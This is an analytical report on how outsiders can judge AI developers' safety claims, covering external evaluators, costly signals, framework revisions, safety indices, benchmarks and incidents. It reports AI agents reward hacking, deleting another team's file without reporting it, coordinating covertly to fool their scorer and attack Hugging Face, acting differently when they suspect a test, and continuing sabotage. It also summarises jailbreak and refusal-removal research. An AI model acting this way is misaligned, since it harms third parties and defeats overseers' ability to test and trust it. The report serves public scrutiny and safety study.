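Legislators, customers and journalists face much the same problem as a court that has to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. A careful company and a merely self-interested one can publish identical promises, so the promise alone is poor evidence of which kind of company wrote it. Five questions help to separate them:

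1. Is the claim specific enough that it could turn out to be false?
2. Can people outside the company check it?
3. Does acting on it cost the company something?
4. Has the company kept its earlier promises?
5. Would the rule the company proposes also bind the company?

These questions help observers judge whether to believe a company. A company can do well on all five and still be wrong about the danger or its ability to control it.

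### Claims that could turn out to be false

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". This claim contains a number, so evidence could disprove it, unlike a statement such as "we take safety seriously". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, compared the public report with a private version.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public statement differed from the private version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the company's best guess but did not disclose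 how close that guess was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could argue about this only because Anthropic had set a threshold instead of just promising to act "when appropriate".

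Many safety frameworks make vague commitments, similar to a promise to act "when appropriate". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with their reasoning and any relevant quotations.

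Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

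The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the standard the graders used. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the ranking is partly out of date. But anyone can look up the vague phrases, and they matter whatever score a framework deserves, because nobody can show that a company broke its word if it said only that it "may consider" doing something.

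Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, suggests in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims one at a time and try to verify or falsify each. An evaluator can then report that a particular claim failed, which is more useful to the public than a general impression that the company seems careful.

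### Claims that outsiders can check

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that statements of principle were not enough to earn trust. They asked developers to make *verifiable claims*, which are precise enough that others can offer evidence for or against them. They suggested institutional measures, such as outside audits and shared records of accidents, as well as software and hardware measures, such as logs of how a developer built a system and better measurement of the computing power it used.

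Outsiders now check frontier AI in three ways, which differ in what the checkers see and whom they depend on.

| | Access | Independence | Power to publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commissioned audit** | Whatever the contract allows | The auditor wants to keep the client | The contract decides | The company |
| **Government testing in Britain** | Models, if the company agrees | The testers have nothing to sell but need the companies' cooperation | The government publishes its own findings | Taxpayers |
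| **METR at Anthropic** | Offices, staff, internal tools and data, within limits | METR takes no payment, but some staff have close ties to people at AI companies | METR publishes its conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public evidence | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment, workspace and computing |

Government testers can find problems that embarrass AI companies. In early August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity test, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu 刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

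Tests of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the July attack on Hugging Face arose during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. A developer may also use a model internally long before releasing it. The risk then depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can examine only from inside the company.

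#### What METR has been allowed to do

METR's access has grown quickly. It once explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. In 2025 it conducted a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, using existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 METR described an exercise in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

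On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement to embed evaluators from METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR would have employee-like access and publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

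METR's fullest account of its work inside Anthropic appeared three weeks later. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the project for 11 weeks from 12 August, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. One measure, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This uncertainty makes it hard to defend a claim that the figure is either below or above two.

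METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting trade secrets would cut the same passages. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

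Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR sells nothing that depends on the answer and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. But METR's judgement is still not evidence that a sceptical reader could examine. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Many employees probably lack that too, so a promise of "employee-like" access is hard to test.

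*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that it has no authority the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges writes that some of these relationships would probably count as conflicts of interest by an accountant's standards.

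METR's small team should be the easiest problem to fix. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The lack of authority is more serious, because Anthropic could end its evaluators' access, which a bank can't do to its government supervisors. METR's main defence is that it could tell the public, but that would hurt Anthropic only while the company cared about its reputation for openness.

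### Acts that cost something

People can also judge a company by what it gives up. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies the theory of costly signals to AI and distinguishes four ways to make a signal costly. A speaker can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, pay an upfront cost that it can't recover, commit to continuing payments, or accept an early cost that it can earn back by behaving as promised.

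"Decoding Intentions," a 2023 report co-written by Helen Toner, cites Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT as an example of a costly signal. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out, and her praise for a competitor was also a costly signal, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the comparison between the two companies.

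A costly act is informative only if it would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. Let *B* be the value to a company of being believed, perhaps in sales, recruits or goodwill from regulators. The act separates the two kinds of company if

*cost to a sincere company* < *B* < *cost to an insincere company*.

Suppose *B* is $400 million, and delaying a new model would cost any company $500 million in lost sales. A sincere company expects to use the time to fix faults that would otherwise cost it $200 million, so its net cost is $300 million and it comes out $100 million ahead. An insincere company doesn't plan to fix anything, so it loses the full $500 million and ends up $100 million behind. Because only the sincere company would delay, observers can treat a delay as evidence of sincerity.

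The signal fails if the delay is too cheap. If it costs only $250 million in lost sales, both companies gain by delaying and observers can't tell them apart. The signal also fails if being believed is worth too much. An insincere company about to sell shares might value a reputation for caution at $600 million, so it would gain even from the $500 million delay. And if nobody can confirm that a delay took place, an insincere company can announce one and keep working at almost no cost.

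#### A model kept from sale

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, anyone who tried to buy it could confirm the restriction. The cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate. The company gave away usage credits and lost nine weeks of ordinary sales, but it sold a similar model afterwards, so it may have only delayed much of that revenue. If it also lacked the computing power to serve a large model to everybody, it gave up even less. The publicity from the restriction lowers the net cost further. The restriction was therefore only a moderately strong signal.

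#### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and signs that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have "critical" cyber abilities.

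The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. According to Liu, the company's revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion and some investors were disappointed. Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the same quarter. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to accept that ongoing expense.

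However, Altman said he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so customers would notice little at first. Liu quotes sceptics who asked what evidence anyone outside OpenAI could see and suspected that "paused for safety" might become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could not confirm the pause itself, though they could confirm the incident behind it because Hugging Face was the victim.

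OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop. Yang's (杨) *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* reports that its researchers took about a week to notice the attack, and that they had tools that could have detected what the model was trying to do but didn't use them on that test because they underestimated the model. A second incident would have been very expensive. The pause is decent evidence that OpenAI responds to accidents but weaker evidence that it would stop before one. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company later paused training for the second time in three months, after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways.

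#### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic said on 30 November that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances its models to safety projects.

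Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But OpenAI had slowed down that autumn too, so Anthropic risked losing less ground than it would have a year earlier.

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after a stock-market debut that raised $81 billion, so the announcement can't have been meant to sell those shares. But it also came too late for investors to consider the delay when deciding whether to buy into the offering.

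Few outsiders could confirm Anthropic's pause in pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished training one set of models and moved on to later stages, as it would in a normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That is plausible, because the claim was so public and it would be difficult to reassign 100 people only on paper. The METR staff in Anthropic's offices are better placed to check than anyone else outside the company, and a published confirmation from them would make this largely private sacrifice a strong signal.

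Amodei says that Anthropic has often made such sacrifices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. A dated list of the sacrifices and their amounts would let readers decide who is right.

### Promises and their revisions

At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Each framework is a set of promises that the company can rewrite at any time, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have revised theirs in ways that weakened some commitments.

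In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under stricter protections, the company narrowed those protections to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee working for a foreign state. It said it would improve its defences against such insiders while preparing for the next level of protection. The change may have been realistic, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that a developer narrows just before it takes effect.

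A bigger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while others raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that some of the safeguards it had promised for future models were more than one company could achieve alone. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also made the company's claims about risk easier to check by adding regular risk reports with outside review, which is how METR came to dispute Anthropic's account of its own research speed.

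In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, saying it would handle persuasion through its rules for users and investigations of misuse.

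Both companies justified giving themselves more freedom with essentially the same argument, that one firm's restraint achieves little if others carry on. The argument has some force, but it makes each company's standard depend on its competitors. If a careful developer promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, a single reckless company can lower everybody's standards. Stelling and colleagues warned about this, and about companies publishing revisions without a record of what changed and why. Without that record, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment.

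The law adds little pressure. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Anthropic took in that much about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 did not closely match their documents. Yang reported that some of the protections OpenAI added in August went beyond its framework, which it planned to revise with help from outside organisations. Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause alone, Anthropic delayed a training run. A weakened promise therefore does not prove that a company has stopped caring about safety, but it makes the next act of restraint depend on what the company's leaders want at the time.

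#### OpenAI's pledge on evaluators

A more recent promise shows how to apply the test. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

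The terms differ between evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, with "scoped rules of access". Apollo also secured the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. That right may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because an evaluator that can't describe its restrictions may appear to approve of things it never saw.

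Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI did not mention that pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which requires less. Two months is a short time to arrange secure access for outsiders, so the pledge is better described as partly kept than as broken. The pledge will be easier to judge when the pilots end and OpenAI has to extend them, widen them or let them lapse.

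### Rules that bind their author

When American regulators set technical standards for telephones in the 1970s, AT&T's new models had to meet them too. A developer that asks for AI regulation can show good faith by proposing something that would change its own behaviour. A useful case is the legal wait of 60 to 90 days between models that Amodei proposed in November. Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of only 14 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

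A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, but it mostly keeps its position if a law makes them all wait. Anthropic is therefore not necessarily hypocritical in accepting at most a quarter of the delay it wants to impose. The 14 days show how long it will wait on its own, and the longer period shows how long it says it would wait if its competitors had to do the same. Only the 14-day commitment is a signal backed by a sacrifice, because Anthropic loses nothing by proposing a law that Congress may never pass.

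Observers can also check a developer's position on liability, because a company that mainly wants protection will ask for rules that shield it from lawsuits. In the November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. These positions would leave Anthropic exposed to claims from people its models harm and to stricter state rules.

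Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden such state rules, so the essay's proposals go further than what the company's lobbyists asked for. The wording of the promised revision will be better evidence than the essay because legislators can copy it into law.

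## Is any AI developer measurably safer than the others?

A developer can be sincere about safety and still build a more dangerous product than a competitor that cares less. So checking whether one developer handles the danger better than the others would requires measuring several companies in the same way. Developers sometimes make this comparison themselves. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". Outsiders have tested such claims by grading companies' practices and measuring how their models behave.

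### Grades for company practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known set of grades. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI and organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. For the summer edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from published documents, test results and a company survey. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode; and Yi Zeng, head of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

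| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
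| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic led in five areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment, where the Future of Life Institute credited the company with a broader set of tests and more outside testing. The gap between the top three and the bottom three is too large to be an accident of grading, but the order at the top is less certain. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether most of the seven experts put Anthropic first or a few unusually high grades raised its average.

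The letter grades also make small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If seven experts each graded OpenAI in all six areas and every grade counted equally, raising three of the 42 grades by one step would have kept it at a C+.

The experts could weight the indicators as they chose, and many of them already worried about extreme risks, so a different panel might have produced different grades. More fundamentally, the index mostly grades policies and disclosure. Information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, and a company can improve there by publishing more, without changing its models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first in a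 separate ranking of safety frameworks, but they too graded documents.

A company can lead the ranking while its own standards decline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found all four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It runs the same benchmarks on different companies' models and publishes the results. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent passes the check on a task without doing what the user wanted, or crosses a boundary to finish it. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and reported nothing.

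The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains. Gray Swan had tested 20 models by early December, including these:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
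| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The maker's name predicts little about a model's rate by itself. The rates of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are about 55 percentage points apart, more than seven times the gap between Neon and the leading OpenAI model. Anthropic's rate also fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. The maker still matters somewhat, because OpenAI and Anthropic built the seven models with the lowest rates. But a customer who picks a trusted developer's cheapest or oldest model could easily get a worse result than with a less trusted company's best one.

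The order of the leaders is uncertain. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Astra and Fable 5.2 differ by less than that. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. The difference between each of these models and Grok 4.7 is too large to be due to chance.

The developers rank differently on resistance to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting this, although their agents cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

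A model can also be safer than others on a test and still be unsafe. Gray Swan found that individual attempts to bypass the safeguards and get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and more than a 99% chance against Neon. Companies may notice and ban such a person first, but the tracker doesn't measure how quickly they do.

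The tracker also leaves out how a company uses its models internally, how well it protects their weights, and what it does when staff find a problem. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents readers from checking them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but another organisation should try to reproduce them before anyone treats OpenAI's first place as settled.

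#### Why cheating rates vary

A model's measured cheating rate depends partly on how testers look for cheating. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on human readers or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known opportunities to cheat in each task, so a program can check whether an agent took one. The US standards agency NIST cautioned that its own figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

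How often an agent cheats also depends on the other agents present. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. A low rate for an agent working alone may therefore not hold when a company runs hundreds of agents together.

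### Incidents and who reports them

Real accidents aren't artificial the way benchmarks are. The most serious accident of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. They studied events from 26 June to 13 July, so the trouble had begun well before the attack became public. Axios' *AI's agent containment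 problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that the researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improved.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The board's powers come from law, so an airline can't negotiate them after a crash.

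Anthropic disclosed four lesser incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the real internet. Anthropic then scanned its records for similar cases and used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no others as severe.

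Based on the public facts, OpenAI's incident was worse. It lasted for days and involved coordination between agents that should have been isolated, while Anthropic's agents had been misinformed about where they were. But both companies wrongly believed that their test environments were sealed, and outside testers made a similar mistake. In the cybersecurity test it reported in August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave both companies' agents internet access, and some used it to take sustained action against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

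#### Why openness can look like carelessness

The public can count only the incidents that somebody finds and reports. Suppose a careful company has five incidents in a year and finds 80% of them, while a careless one has 20 and finds 10%. If both publish everything they find, the careful company reports four and the careless one two. A reader who compares these totals will think the careless company is safer, even though it had four times as many incidents.

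Anthropic risked looking less safe by searching its own records for incidents. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) mentioned its incidents together with OpenAI's, as cases of agents hacking into companies from supposedly secure environments. A developer that had never searched would not have appeared there. The Future of Life Institute's index has roughly the opposite bias because it rewards disclosure. Disclosing accidents can therefore raise a company's grade while increasing its number of known accidents.

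Reports from users have a similar problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents from public websites. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe, but nobody has verified the complaints. A popular model will also attract more complaints than an obscure one that misbehaves just as often.

For a fair comparison, every developer would have to search for the same kinds of event with similar thoroughness and publish how many hours its agents had worked. The chemical industry's compulsory emissions reports came close to this, but AI has no equivalent.

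### Models that recognise a test

Benchmarks at least give every model the same chance to misbehave. But they are useful only if a model behaves in a test much as it would in real use, and models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that detects these signs may behave better than usual.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that, in tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. More generally, the institute found that several properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

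The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast the problem grew. Suspicion of a test was most common in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

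Evaluation awareness can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose model A cheats on 1% of the tasks it flags as likely tests and 40% of the tasks it doesn't. If it flags 96% of benchmark tasks, its measured cheating rate is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 40%, or about 2.6%. Model B never flags a task as a test and cheats on 5% of all tasks. A cheats about half as often as B on the benchmark, but eight times as often in real use if it flags none of the tasks there.

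There is no public evidence that this has happened to any model in Gray Swan's table, and a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. But a low measured rate can no longer rule out the possibility, and the companies know this. In the same system card summary where it called Mythos 5 better behaved than other developers' models, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put its suspicion into words.

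Reading a model's private reasoning helps testers notice what its answers conceal. In one set of UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview took over work in which an earlier agent had reasoned about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and visible behaviour disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI did not know why. If models also stop writing down their suspicions, reading their reasoning will become a weaker check.

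Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. AISI built a tool for this on top of Petri, an open-source testing program. The Institute for Security and Technology favours relying less on tests before release and more on staged releases and continuous monitoring of real use. But developers hold the data on real use, so comparing companies would require each of them to share it with the same outsider.

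### Does safety require closed weights?

A developer that keeps its weights private can still control a model after release, which is the strongest technical argument for letting a few companies control the most capable AI. An open-weight developer has to do all its safety work before release, because nobody can recall a published copy.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the model's weights in November. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

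The removal was a real precaution with a modest effect. It doubled the model's failures on that test, from 9.5% to 19%, but offset only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model. Hacking ability may be especially hard to remove, because finding a security flaw draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and a model without those skills would be of little use to programmers.

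The more common safeguard, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, is easy to undo once the weights are public. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) removed most of the refusals from one of Meta's models with a little more training, for less than $200. Removing the dangerous knowledge itself is harder to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data, and the model resisted relearning the knowledge even when trained on 300 million tokens of such text. It could still use the information when it was supplied in a prompt, so filtering protects less well against a user who already has the right documents.

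#### Marginal risk

Whether a release is too dangerous depends on what attackers could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines *marginal risk* as the risk an open model adds to what already exists. To measure it, assessors identify the threat, then estimate how large it would be without open models and how well existing defences work. They then estimate what the open model adds and how easily people could defend against the addition, and state the assumptions behind their answer. A model that only repeats instructions anyone can find in a library has a small marginal risk, even if the instructions are dangerous. The paper found that existing research had not measured marginal risk well enough in several areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

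OpenAI applied a version of this test before releasing an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The modified model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and at most slightly better at biology than open models already available. Testing a modified model made sense because OpenAI could not rely on the original's refusals.

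The marginal test's weakness is that its baseline moves. Suppose five successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, taking it from 30% to 80%. A rule that permits any release adding 10 points or less would permit all five. The result also depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher on the hacking test than its predecessor, but 9.5 points lower than the unfiltered version of itself. The most relevant comparison is with the other open models available that November, which requires their scores on the same test.

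Closed models have no clear advantage on cheating, which is a different kind of danger from misuse. The four open-weight models on Gray Swan's list cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, more often than most closed models but less often than the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Private weights also did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it belonged to the company holding the weights. Closed control lets a developer restrain its customers and respond after an accident, but restraining the developer itself requires someone else.

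#### What outside researchers have added

Much of the evidence about AI's dangers comes from people who do not build frontier models, and some of them needed open weights for their research. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used open models to find strings of characters that made a chatbot answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose developers could then work on defences. An attacker could have used the same method, so this research is evidence for both sides of the argument over open weights.

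Other contributions needed only a way to use the models. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests, so some high scores may reflect shortcuts rather than skill. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. The competitions have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models, and Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes.

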